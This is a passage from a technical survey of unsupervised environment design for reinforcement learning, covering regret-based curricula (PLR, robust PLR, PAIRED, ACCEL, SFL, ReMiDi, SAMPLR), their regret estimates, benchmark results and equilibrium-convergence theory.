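Here $S_i$ is the level's score, $h$ converts scores or their ranks into weights, $c$ is the current episode number, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the level was last sampled. The designer sets $\rho$, which is the weight on age, and $\beta$, which controls how strongly sampling favours high scores.

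Suppose the memory holds three levels with scores of 6, 3 and 1, last played 1, 4 and 5 episodes ago. With $h(S) = S$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the first level has a replay probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The other two have probabilities of 0.33 and 0.22. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 squares the scores, which raises the first level's share of the score term from 60% to 78%. The rule is still used, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, to decide which stored levels to repeat.

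### Why training on less data can help

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a small change to PLR, called **robust PLR**. It runs the policy on new random levels only to calculate their scores, and trains the policy only on replayed levels.

The argument treats ordinary PLR as a game with two environment players. One replays levels with high regret, and the other picks levels at random. If a fraction $p$ of the training episodes are replays and all returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, the learner's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the smallest possible value by up to

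$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the episodes are replayed, this bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. If random levels never affect the policy, $p$ is effectively 1 and the bound is zero.

An example adapted from their proof shows how random levels can do harm. It has two special levels and a very large number of ordinary ones. The table gives the returns of four policies.

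| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Any ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| P4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An even mixture of P1 and P2 has a regret of 0.5 on each special level and 0.3 on the ordinary ones. No strategy has a smaller maximum regret. A learner that trains only on the two special levels, each half the time, gets an average return of 0.5 with P1 or P2 and 0.3 with P3 or P4, so switching away from the even mixture of P1 and P2 would not increase its return.

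Now suppose half of the training episodes use random levels, which are almost always ordinary. P1 and P2 then earn 0.25 on average, while P3 and P4 still earn 0.3, so the learner switches to P3 and P4. An even mixture of those two has a regret of 0.7 on each special level. The random episodes therefore improve the policy on ordinary levels but make it worse on the special levels, where its regret is highest.

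The guarantee assumes that training reaches equilibrium and that the environment player finds the levels with the highest regret. Robust PLR can replay only levels that its generator produces, and it has to estimate their regret.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on eight kinds of maze and on a car-racing game. In the racing game, the generator draws each training track as a smooth loop through up to 12 points. The agent is then tested on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw this way. They also tested a hybrid in which PAIRED's adversary supplies the new levels. The table gives average scores over ten training runs per method.

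| Training | Test mazes | Formula One circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adversary | 0.0 | – |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR reached these scores with half as many policy updates as PLR, because it used half of its episodes only to score environments. When it trained twice as long in the mazes, to match PLR's number of updates, its score rose to 0.7. It had a clear lead on the circuits and also beat the best previously published racing policy, which scored 477.

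PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation on both tasks. In the racing game, its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist. These tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist got so bad that it could no longer drive the game's original, easy tracks. Comparing the protagonist with a second learner carries this risk because the adversary's reward depends on the difference between two imperfect policies. The adversary can widen this difference without finding a level that teaches the protagonist anything useful.

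### Editing levels that already work

The larger the level space, the less often a random generator produces useful levels. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore make small changes to levels that already have high estimated regret. Their method is called ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels). In the mazes, it works as follows:

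1. In one episode out of five, generate a new level, which can be just an empty room. Run the policy to score the level, but don't train on it.
2. In the other four, replay a level from memory, as in robust PLR, and train the policy on it.
3. Make five random edits to the replayed level. Each one adds or removes a block or moves the goal.
4. Run the policy on the edited level without training, and store the level if its score is high enough.

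Editing works best if similar levels have similar regret. One extra block can change a level's regret sharply by sealing off the goal, but an edited level enters the memory only if its own score is high. Edits can also discourage memorisation. In one example, three descendants of the same maze looked alike from the starting square, but the agent had to take a different route in each.

Difficulty builds up over many generations. Parker-Holder and colleagues traced the descendants of one maze and used them to test policies from four stages of training. All four policies could solve generation 27, but only the two with the most training did well on generation 63.

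They compared ACCEL with the other methods on 12 test mazes and on a two-legged walker that has to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. In this table, "PLR" means the robust version. A return of about 300 counts as solving the walking task.

| Training | Mazes solved (%) | Walker's mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adversary | 5 | −6 |
| PAIRED | 39 | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | 62 | 61 |
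| PLR | 71 | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88 | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from simple levels | 90 | 203 |

Starting from simple levels made little difference in the mazes but a large difference for the walker. Many of the random terrains are too hard for an untrained agent, which may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

Separate, shorter experiments suggest that the editing itself matters. With random edits, the policy solved 79% of the test mazes. With an equal number of new random levels in place of the edits, it solved 58%. With an editor trained to maximise estimated regret, it solved 74%, so training the editor brought no benefit over random edits.

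The policies were also tested on mazes much larger than the 15-by-15 grids they had trained on. On 51-by-51 mazes, ACCEL solved 53%, PLR solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful policies roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On 101-by-101 mazes, ACCEL solved only 8%, and PLR and domain randomisation solved 4% each.

### How good is domain randomisation?

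Reported results for domain randomisation vary widely, even on the same test. In Labyrinth, Dennis and colleagues found a success rate of 0%, Jiang and colleagues about 20% with up to 25 wall blocks per training maze, and Parker-Holder and colleagues 45% with up to 60 blocks.

The random generator explains much of this variation. According to Jiang and colleagues, the domain randomisation in the original PAIRED experiments used only 25 blocks, whereas PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomisation did better than PAIRED. After 500 million steps, domain randomisation and all the replay methods solved nearly all attempts on most of the test mazes. Jiang and colleagues chose 25 blocks for their main comparison because the methods were too hard to tell apart with 50. That choice is reasonable for ranking methods, but a designer could have got much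 of the same benefit by increasing the number of blocks in the random generator.

Parker-Holder and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small grid with deadly lava squares. One generator set each lava square separately, and another first set the total number of lava squares, between 0 and 20. On test levels with ten lava squares, domain randomisation succeeded 12% of the time with the first generator and 33% with the second, although the second figure varied widely between runs. ACCEL succeeded 49% of the time. On a human-designed lava level, neither ACCEL nor domain randomisation succeeded more than 5% of the time.

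Parker-Holder and colleagues gave each of their own maze policies 20,000 updates, but the methods used different amounts of simulation. At 8,192 steps of experience per update, domain randomisation needs about 164 million steps. PLR used 327 million and ACCEL 369 million, because they also run the policy on levels just to score them. Domain randomisation might have closed part of the gap with the same amount of simulation.

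Later work is more consistent. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 re-implementation by Coward, Beukman and Foerster as evidence that domain randomisation can compete with other UED methods in simple environments. They cite Kinetix, a collection of physics tasks that Matthews and colleagues published in 2025, as evidence that it is weak in more complex ones.

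Monette and colleagues' comparison covers three environments, with ten runs per method. It includes domain randomisation, PLR and two newer methods, Sampling for Learnability (SFL) and their own NCC. SFL favours levels that the policy solves only some of the time. NCC learns how much weight to give each stored level, using either regret or learnability as the score.

In simple mazes with 60 walls, the methods' learning curves overlapped heavily. NCC did best, and its lead was much larger on the solvable levels where policies performed worst. In XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with varied rules and goals, NCC solved considerably more tasks than the older methods, but only when it used learnability. In Craftax, a complex survival game, NCC and a generalised form of SFL did about equally well, and both beat PLR.

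The Craftax test levels came from the same distribution as the random training levels, so the result shows that drawing training levels at random from the test distribution is not necessarily the quickest way to do well on it.

Monette and colleagues also report that replay and sampling methods tend to work best when the policy trains on some unfiltered random levels as well. This seems to conflict with the case for robust PLR, which had better test results without training on such levels. But the theory concerns worst-case regret at equilibrium, and random levels may still help a policy that is far from equilibrium or whose regret estimates are poor.

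### What the methods cost to run

PAIRED is the slowest of the older methods to train, because two learners have to play every level and a third network has to learn to build the levels. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, 250 million steps on Tesla V100 graphics processors took about 40 hours with domain randomisation, 50 with the worst-case adversary, 100 with the PLR variants and 160 with the PAIRED variants.

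Newer software has made these experiments much cheaper and has almost removed the extra cost of replay. Monette and colleagues report these times for a single run on one graphics processor, in hours and minutes:

| Training | Mazes | XLand-Minigrid | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0:43 | 2:42 | 3:28 |
| PLR | 0:45 | 2:48 | 3:25 |
| SFL | 0:28 | 9:17 | 4:29 |
| NCC with learnability | 1:03 | 3:32 | 5:35 |

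SFL was the fastest method in the mazes, though the NCC runs there used a different processor from the others. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL was by far the slowest, taking more than three times as long as PLR.

ACCEL also runs on a single graphics processor. Its walker needed about 2.1 billion steps, less than 0.5% of the experience used by POET, an earlier method that evolves terrains together with a population of specialist walkers. This comparison slightly overstates ACCEL's advantage, because POET's specialists may solve terrains that ACCEL's single generalist cannot. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested their walkers on six of POET's hardest terrains, the average success rate was 12% on one and at most 3% on the other five.

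## When is regret the wrong guide?

Environment design methods select levels with high regret on the assumption that the policy can still improve there. Beukman and colleagues found a counterexample, a set of levels with two T-shaped mazes and many ordinary ones. The T-mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward in these two mazes is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. In the ordinary mazes, it is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing.

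Suppose the policy turns left with probability $x$. Its expected return is $2x-1$ if the goal is on the left and $1-2x$ if it is on the right. The best return is 1 in both mazes, so the regrets are $2(1-x)$ and $2x$. The larger regret is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where both regrets equal 1.

In an ordinary maze, even a policy that always fails has a regret of only 0.9, so the adversary offers only the two T-mazes, each half the time. The learner can't gain by changing its policy, because every policy that picks an arm averages 0 against this mix. The players are therefore at an equilibrium, although the learner's policy may be unable to solve any ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this **regret stagnation**. A policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze would be far more useful, but its maximum regret is also 1, so minimax regret ranks the two policies equally.

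### Playing the game again on the remaining levels

Their remedy, **Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret**, chooses among the tied policies by playing a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary regret game.
2. Take every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when this policy plays the adversary's chosen levels. Fix the policy's behaviour after those sequences.
3. Play the regret game again on the remaining levels, changing only how the policy behaves after other sequences.
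4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first game fixes how the policy plays the coin toss. The second game contains only ordinary mazes, which look different from the coin toss, so the policy can learn to solve them.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each new game leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the maximum regret on the remaining ones. The policy behaves as before on the earlier levels, and it can always keep its old behaviour on the others. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. However, its regret on the later levels may not be the lowest possible, because some may begin like an earlier level, where its behaviour is already fixed.

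Their algorithm, **ReMiDi** (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates this with a few rounds of robust PLR. Each round fills a new memory with high-regret levels and rejects any that the policy can't distinguish from those in earlier memories. The policy then trains only on the parts of an episode that could not have occurred in an earlier level. This requires knowing which sequences are possible in each level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their test environments, but it would often be impractical elsewhere.

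One test was a game with 64 levers, where the correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The adversary can hide which lever is correct, which makes all payoffs ten times larger. A policy that guesses at random has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. On those levels, the robust PLR and ReMiDi policies both guessed correctly about one time in 64. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's policy always pulled the correct lever, while robust PLR's policy failed.

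The results were similar when the adversary could give a simulated robot a guessing task instead of a walking task. ReMiDi's average walking returns on four robots ranged from 193 to 344, compared with −50 to 126 for robust PLR. The contrast was weaker in mazes where the adversary could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on blindfolded levels, but its policy solved many ordinary test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's.

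Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to contain regret that no policy can remove, and gave both methods the exact regret. They acknowledge that stagnation had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some, a single policy can do well on every level. The methods also used only rough estimates of regret, which made them less likely to get stuck on the levels where regret is highest. Better estimates could make stagnation more common.

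### How the usual estimates go wrong

PLR and ACCEL usually replace regret with one of two scores. Both use the value function $V(s)$, which is the learner's own prediction of its return from state $s$ onwards. **Positive value loss** (PVL) measures how far the policy exceeds this prediction:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \max\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\; 0\right), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

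Here $T$ is the length of the episode, $\delta_t$ is the error in a one-step prediction, and $\lambda$ controls how much later errors count. **Maximum Monte Carlo** (MaxMC) compares the prediction with $R_{max}$, the highest return the learner has ever had on the level:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(R_{max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Both can give a solved level a higher score than an unsolved one. Suppose two mazes look the same until the last step. The policy always solves maze A, for a return of 0.9, and always fails in maze B, where another policy could also have earned 0.9. Maze A comes up twice as often, so the learner correctly predicts an average return of 0.6. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the scores are:

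| | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A, always solved | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Maze B, always failed | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |

PVL gives maze B a score of zero because the result is worse than predicted and the formula replaces negative totals with zero. MaxMC gives it a low score because the learner has never seen a good return there. A single lucky success would raise maze B's MaxMC score to 0.3, which would only match maze A's.

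Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether this happens in practice in JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot navigates using laser distance readings. They took the best policy that PLR had trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC scores did not correlate with whether the policy solved a level only some of the time, and correlated slightly with its success rate. PVL did a little better, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many levels the policy had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because returns are hard to predict when the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

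PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two learners instead of using a value function, but the estimate fails when both lack the same skill. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent may need a key to open a locked door. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so if neither has learned to use keys, the estimated regret is zero in a maze that requires one. PAIRED's policy did extremely badly on test mazes where the key was necessary.

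### Levels the policy solves sometimes

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by **learnability**, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance of a success to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. For a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regret is $1-p$, so the two are easy to compare:

| Success rate $p$ | Regret | Learnability |
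|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest on levels that can be solved but that the policy never solves, where the policy may have no successes to learn from. These levels have zero learnability, so a curriculum that selects levels by learnability leaves them out until training on other levels lets the policy solve them occasionally. It also leaves out unsolvable levels, which have zero learnability too, without anyone having to identify them.

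Their method, SFL, alternates between testing and training. By default, it runs the policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. The testing needs a fast simulator, because estimating a low success rate takes many attempts. A policy that solves a level 10% of the time will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and the level will then appear to have a learnability of zero.

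To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each policy ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then reran each policy on the levels where it had done worst, since some of the bad results would have been bad luck. In JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on its worst levels than PLR, ACCEL or domain randomisation did on theirs. In ordinary grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on human-designed tests, but SFL again had a clear lead on the worst levels.

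One comparison suggests that the problem was the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with a different score, $1-p$, and let it choose only from solvable levels. On those levels the score is close to true regret, and this was the only method that matched SFL on both the worst levels and the human-designed ones. Without the restriction it did badly, because impossible levels got the highest score.

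But learnability doesn't solve the problem of the T-mazes. A policy that tosses a coin succeeds half the time in each, so both have the maximum learnability of 0.25 and keep it throughout training. SFL would still offer some ordinary mazes, since half of its training levels are random. Learnability also needs a clear line between success and failure, although the variance of a level's returns could replace the score where there is no such line.

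### Newer estimates of regret

Other researchers have tried to improve the estimate of regret. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to predict what the environment will do next, and adds that model's average error to PVL. A level then scores highly if the learner misjudges either the return or the effects of its actions. *TRACED* also gives a level a bonus, called co-learnability, if the estimated regret on the levels replayed next tends to fall after the policy trains on that level.

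After 10,000 updates, TRACED solved 66% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL and 45% for robust PLR. After 20,000 updates, ACCEL reached 60% and robust PLR 65%, so TRACED did about as well with half the training. Most of the gain came from the prediction error. In a smaller experiment with five runs per variant, ACCEL solved 49%. Adding only the prediction error raised this to 65%, adding only the co-learnability bonus lowered it to 40%, and adding both raised it to 70%. In JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as SFL over three runs. Cho and colleagues note that the prediction error becomes noisy when the environment is highly random, because no model can predict random outcomes.

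*Improving Regret Approximation* proposes a different score, **maximised negative advantage** (MNA), which looks for moments when the policy threw away a good position. It uses estimates of the return from step $t$ that combine the rewards of the next $m$ steps with the predicted value after them:

$$R_t^{(m)} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^m V(s_{t+m}), \qquad \hat{G}_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le m \le n} R_t^{(m)} - R_t^{(n)}$$

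The second formula subtracts the latest estimate from the highest one along the way. Suppose the predicted value goes from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.1, with no rewards and no discounting. The policy went from a position worth 0.8 to one worth 0.1, so the score is 0.7. MNA averages these scores over the episode and over different values of $n$.

In the earlier example, the successful episodes in maze A now score 0, while terms that reach the end of a failed episode in maze B score 0.6, which is the right order. But the value function can overestimate an impossible level, so MNA sets the score to zero if the policy has never solved the level. MNA would still ignore maze B until the policy first solves it.

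The same paper introduces **DEGen** (Dynamic Environment Generation), a level builder that fills in each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. The builder can then receive a reward for each part separately, so it can more easily learn which choices made the level hard. The table gives the percentage of test attempts solved, averaged over eight runs. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place.

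| Training | Mazes | Mazes with a locked door | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR with PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR with MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| DEGen with MNA | 96 | 93 | 49 |

PLR solved 3% of the locked-door mazes when it used PVL as its score and 84% when it used MNA, with the rest of the method unchanged. Most random mazes with a door can be solved without the key, so a useful score has to pick out the few that can't. Training DEGen's builder to maximise PVL or MaxMC produced policies that were no better than those from domain randomisation, and usually worse.

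No score was best everywhere. In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are probably hard, so a score that favours harder levels may be less useful there. SFL almost completely failed. DEGen's advantage grew with maze size. On 21-by-21 training mazes with a locked door, it solved 80% of test attempts, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, both using MNA, but it took about four times as long to train as they did.

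### False beliefs about chance events

Even an adversary with exact regret can teach the policy something false about how often things happen. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car and black ice, which the car can't see in advance. If the adversary offers icy roads much more often than they really occur, the car learns to drive slowly in all weather. ("Aleatoric" uncertainty comes from chance, so the learner can't remove it by collecting more data.)

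They tested the problem in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without being told which is the right choice. The apple is right 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, and the banana is right the rest of the time and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana is better, because it earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, while always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

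A regret-seeking adversary can change these odds. If the learner always picks the banana, the adversary offers levels where the apple is right, and if the learner switches, the adversary switches too. At equilibrium the apple is right in 10/13 of the levels, or 77%, which makes the two fruits equally good. The learner then picks the apple 3/13 of the time, which earns about 2.8 under the real odds instead of 3. In the experiment, robust PLR didn't reach even this equilibrium. The right fruit kept changing during training, and the policy did worse than one trained with domain randomisation.

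The simple fix is to let the adversary choose the number of rooms but draw the fruit with its real probabilities. This worked well because the fruit affects only the last reward. It works less well for ice, because a learner that drives on ice only as often as in real life gets very little practice handling skids.

Jiang and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose the ice too, but correct what the policy learns from it. Their method is called SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR). At each step of a training episode, it does the following:

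1. The policy chooses an action, given everything it has observed so far in the adversary's level.
2. The program calculates how likely each possible state of the road is, given the same observations and the real frequency of ice. It draws one state from these probabilities.
3. The program applies the policy's action in that imagined state and records the reward and the next state.
4. The policy learns from the imagined result, while the episode continues in the adversary's level.

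The training objective is

$$\bar{U}_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \bar{P}(\theta \mid \tau)}\big[U(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)\big]\Big]$$

The adversary influences only $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of histories $\tau$ from which the policy learns to act. The real probabilities $\bar{P}$ determine what each history implies about the level $\theta$.

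For example, suppose driving fast earns 10 on a dry stretch and −20 on ice, while driving slowly always earns 5. If 5% of stretches are icy, driving fast earns 8.5 on average and is the better choice. If the adversary makes half of them icy, driving fast earns −5 on average, and ordinary training teaches the car to go slowly. With SAMPLR, the car still learns to drive fast when it has seen no sign of ice. After a skid, the probability of more ice might rise to 60%. Driving fast would then earn −8 on average, so the car learns to slow down. The adversary's icy roads give it many chances to practise this.

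Jiang and colleagues proved that if training reaches equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is close to optimal under the real probabilities in the situations that arise on every possible level, including rare ones. Training on levels at their real frequencies guarantees only that the policy is close to optimal on average.

The test used the Formula One circuits with invisible ice, which covered about 6% of the track on average in training. The table gives average returns over ten runs. "Real ice" means the adversary could not choose the ice.

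| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with real ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice better than the other methods without doing worse at the normal frequency. Robust PLR had the lowest average at every frequency because its policy had trained on too little ice. Dry tracks allow higher returns, which probably made their estimated regret higher, so PLR replayed them more often.

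SAMPLR requires the real frequencies and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In the driving experiment, a second simulator produced the imagined results exactly, but a designer without one would have to learn a model. The method also assumes that the adversary sometimes offers each level that can really occur. Beukman and colleagues point out that an adversary stuck on the T-mazes doesn't do this, so correcting the beliefs would not stop the stagnation.

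### When a language model writes the tasks

Choosing among existing levels doesn't help if none of them teaches the skill the learner lacks. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), a language model writes new levels for Craftax as Python programs. Each program can change the map, the agent's starting equipment and the rules of combat, and it defines what counts as success.

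The system builds on levels that the policy solves at least half the time but whose existing variations it solves less than a quarter of the time. It picks one of these levels with probability proportional to $p(1-p)$. The language model receives a description of the level and the policy's success rates, then writes a variation. Learnability also determines which old levels to replay. A fifth of all training takes place in the normal game.

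The success rate is informative only if the policy is actually trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and a policy can collect these and ignore the level's goal. The level would then look too hard when the policy had never attempted it. The system therefore adds a bonus for reaching the goal:

$$B_t = \max(d,\; 2R_{t-1})$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the policy's recent average return in the normal game and $d$ is a fixed minimum, so the goal is always worth at least twice what the policy usually earns in a whole game. The agent earns nothing for achievements that the level gives it at the start.

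After two billion steps, the average return on new Craftax worlds was 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. The policy made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. It defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, and no other method's policy ever defeated one.

Removing parts of the system shows where the gain came from. When the language model received no information about the policy or earlier levels, the return fell to 41.1, so generated levels alone did not help. When it could set goals but not change the world, the return was 42.8. Choosing the starting level at random instead of by learnability lowered the return only to 46.4 but almost eliminated victories over gnome warriors, so learnability mattered most for the hardest skills.

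In task-proposing self-play, one language model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and the writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles on programming problems and checks the answers by running code. If the solver's success rate is $\bar{p}$, the writer's reward is $1-\bar{p}$, except that it is 0 when the solver always fails. For a solvable problem, $1-\bar{p}$ is the regret, and the exception excludes problems nobody has solved.

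*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the highest reward for a success rate of one half:

$$r = 1 - 2\,\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

For a problem with a success rate of 0.1, the writer therefore earns 0.9 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. The rules differ less in practice, because the system estimates the success rate from a few attempts. With eight attempts, the solver often fails every time on a very hard problem, and the writer then gets nothing. The writer's expected reward under the first rule is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest at a true success rate of about 0.26.

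R-Zero has no outside check on the answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct and sets $\hat{p}$ to the share of attempts that give that answer. An ambiguous question can split the answers evenly and earn the writer the full reward, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it.

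## Does training reach the equilibrium that the theory assumes?

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR and SAMPLR all apply to players already at an equilibrium. Nobody knows in general whether training brings two neural networks to an equilibrium.

### PAIRED's theorem and its two assumptions

Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax regret policy under two assumptions:

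1. The protagonist, the antagonist and the adversary are at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them gains by changing alone.
2. The antagonist and the adversary are jointly best-responding to the protagonist, so they could not raise the regret even by changing together.

The proof merges the antagonist and the adversary into one player, which picks a level and a policy for playing it. This player's payoff is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist's payoff is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. By the two assumptions, each player best-responds to the other, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The minimax theorem then implies that the protagonist's strategy minimises the merged player's maximum payoff. Since the merged player can pair any level with the best policy for it, this maximum is the protagonist's largest regret.

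The second assumption is essential. Suppose some mazes have a locked door and neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can use keys. The adversary offers only mazes without doors, which both learners solve perfectly. If the adversary alone switches to a locked maze, both learners fail and the regret stays at zero. If the antagonist alone learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because none of the mazes offered requires one. This is therefore an equilibrium, although the protagonist would fail in every locked maze.

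Without the second assumption, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist can always copy the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium can't be above zero. If any level had positive regret, the adversary would already have switched to it. But if the antagonist is weak, the protagonist can meet this guarantee and still perform poorly.

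Sometimes no equilibrium meets both assumptions. In the T-mazes, where neither learner can see which side the goal is on, the merged player has to choose the goal's side at random and send the antagonist to whichever side it picks. An antagonist that can't see the adversary's choice can't reliably match it. If the adversary and antagonist settle on one side, the protagonist learns to go there too.

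### Two networks instead of a payoff table

Monette and colleagues object to the first assumption. The proof treats the game as a payoff table with a finite list of deterministic policies, but PAIRED trains neural networks by gradient steps, small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the payoff fastest.

In a payoff table, a strategy halfway between two others earns the average of their payoffs, and the minimax theorem relies on this. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their payoffs. If one network always turns left at a fork and another always turns right, a network with the average of their weights may walk into the wall. The payoff can therefore have many separate peaks and valleys for both players, which makes the problem **nonconvex-nonconcave**. The minimax theorem doesn't generally apply to such problems, and training can stall far from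 any equilibrium or never settle.

### Going round in circles

Training can fail to settle even when each player controls a single number. Suppose the learner chooses $x$ to make $xy$ small, and the adversary chooses $y$ to make it large. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1x$$

Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). The squared distance from the equilibrium after any step is

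$$(x-0.1y)^2 + (y+0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, with each step. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and each lap is 37% wider than the last. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop it.

Now subtract $y^2/2$ from the adversary's payoff. Its update becomes $y \leftarrow y + 0.1(x-y)$, and the two updates together are

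$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix have size $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954. This is the spectral radius, which gives the long-run rate of change, so the distance now shrinks by nearly 5% per step and falls to roughly 1% of its starting value after 100 steps. The penalty helps because it makes the adversary's payoff **strongly concave**, so that it curves downwards everywhere. For each $x$ the adversary now has a single best reply, $y = x$, and its updates move it towards that reply.

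Another remedy is to average the players' strategies over time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the averages approach an equilibrium if both players use no-regret algorithms. (Regret here means how far a player falls short of the best single strategy in hindsight, not regret on a level.) But the proof assumes a convex-concave game. Averaging the weights of many networks also has the problem described above, which the designer can avoid by keeping a population of policies and picking among them at random.

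Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, give an algorithm that brings the players' current strategies to the equilibrium without averaging, even if each player sees only the payoffs of its own choices. The error shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Their proof covers payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, such as $xy$.

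### A smoother payoff and a faster adversary

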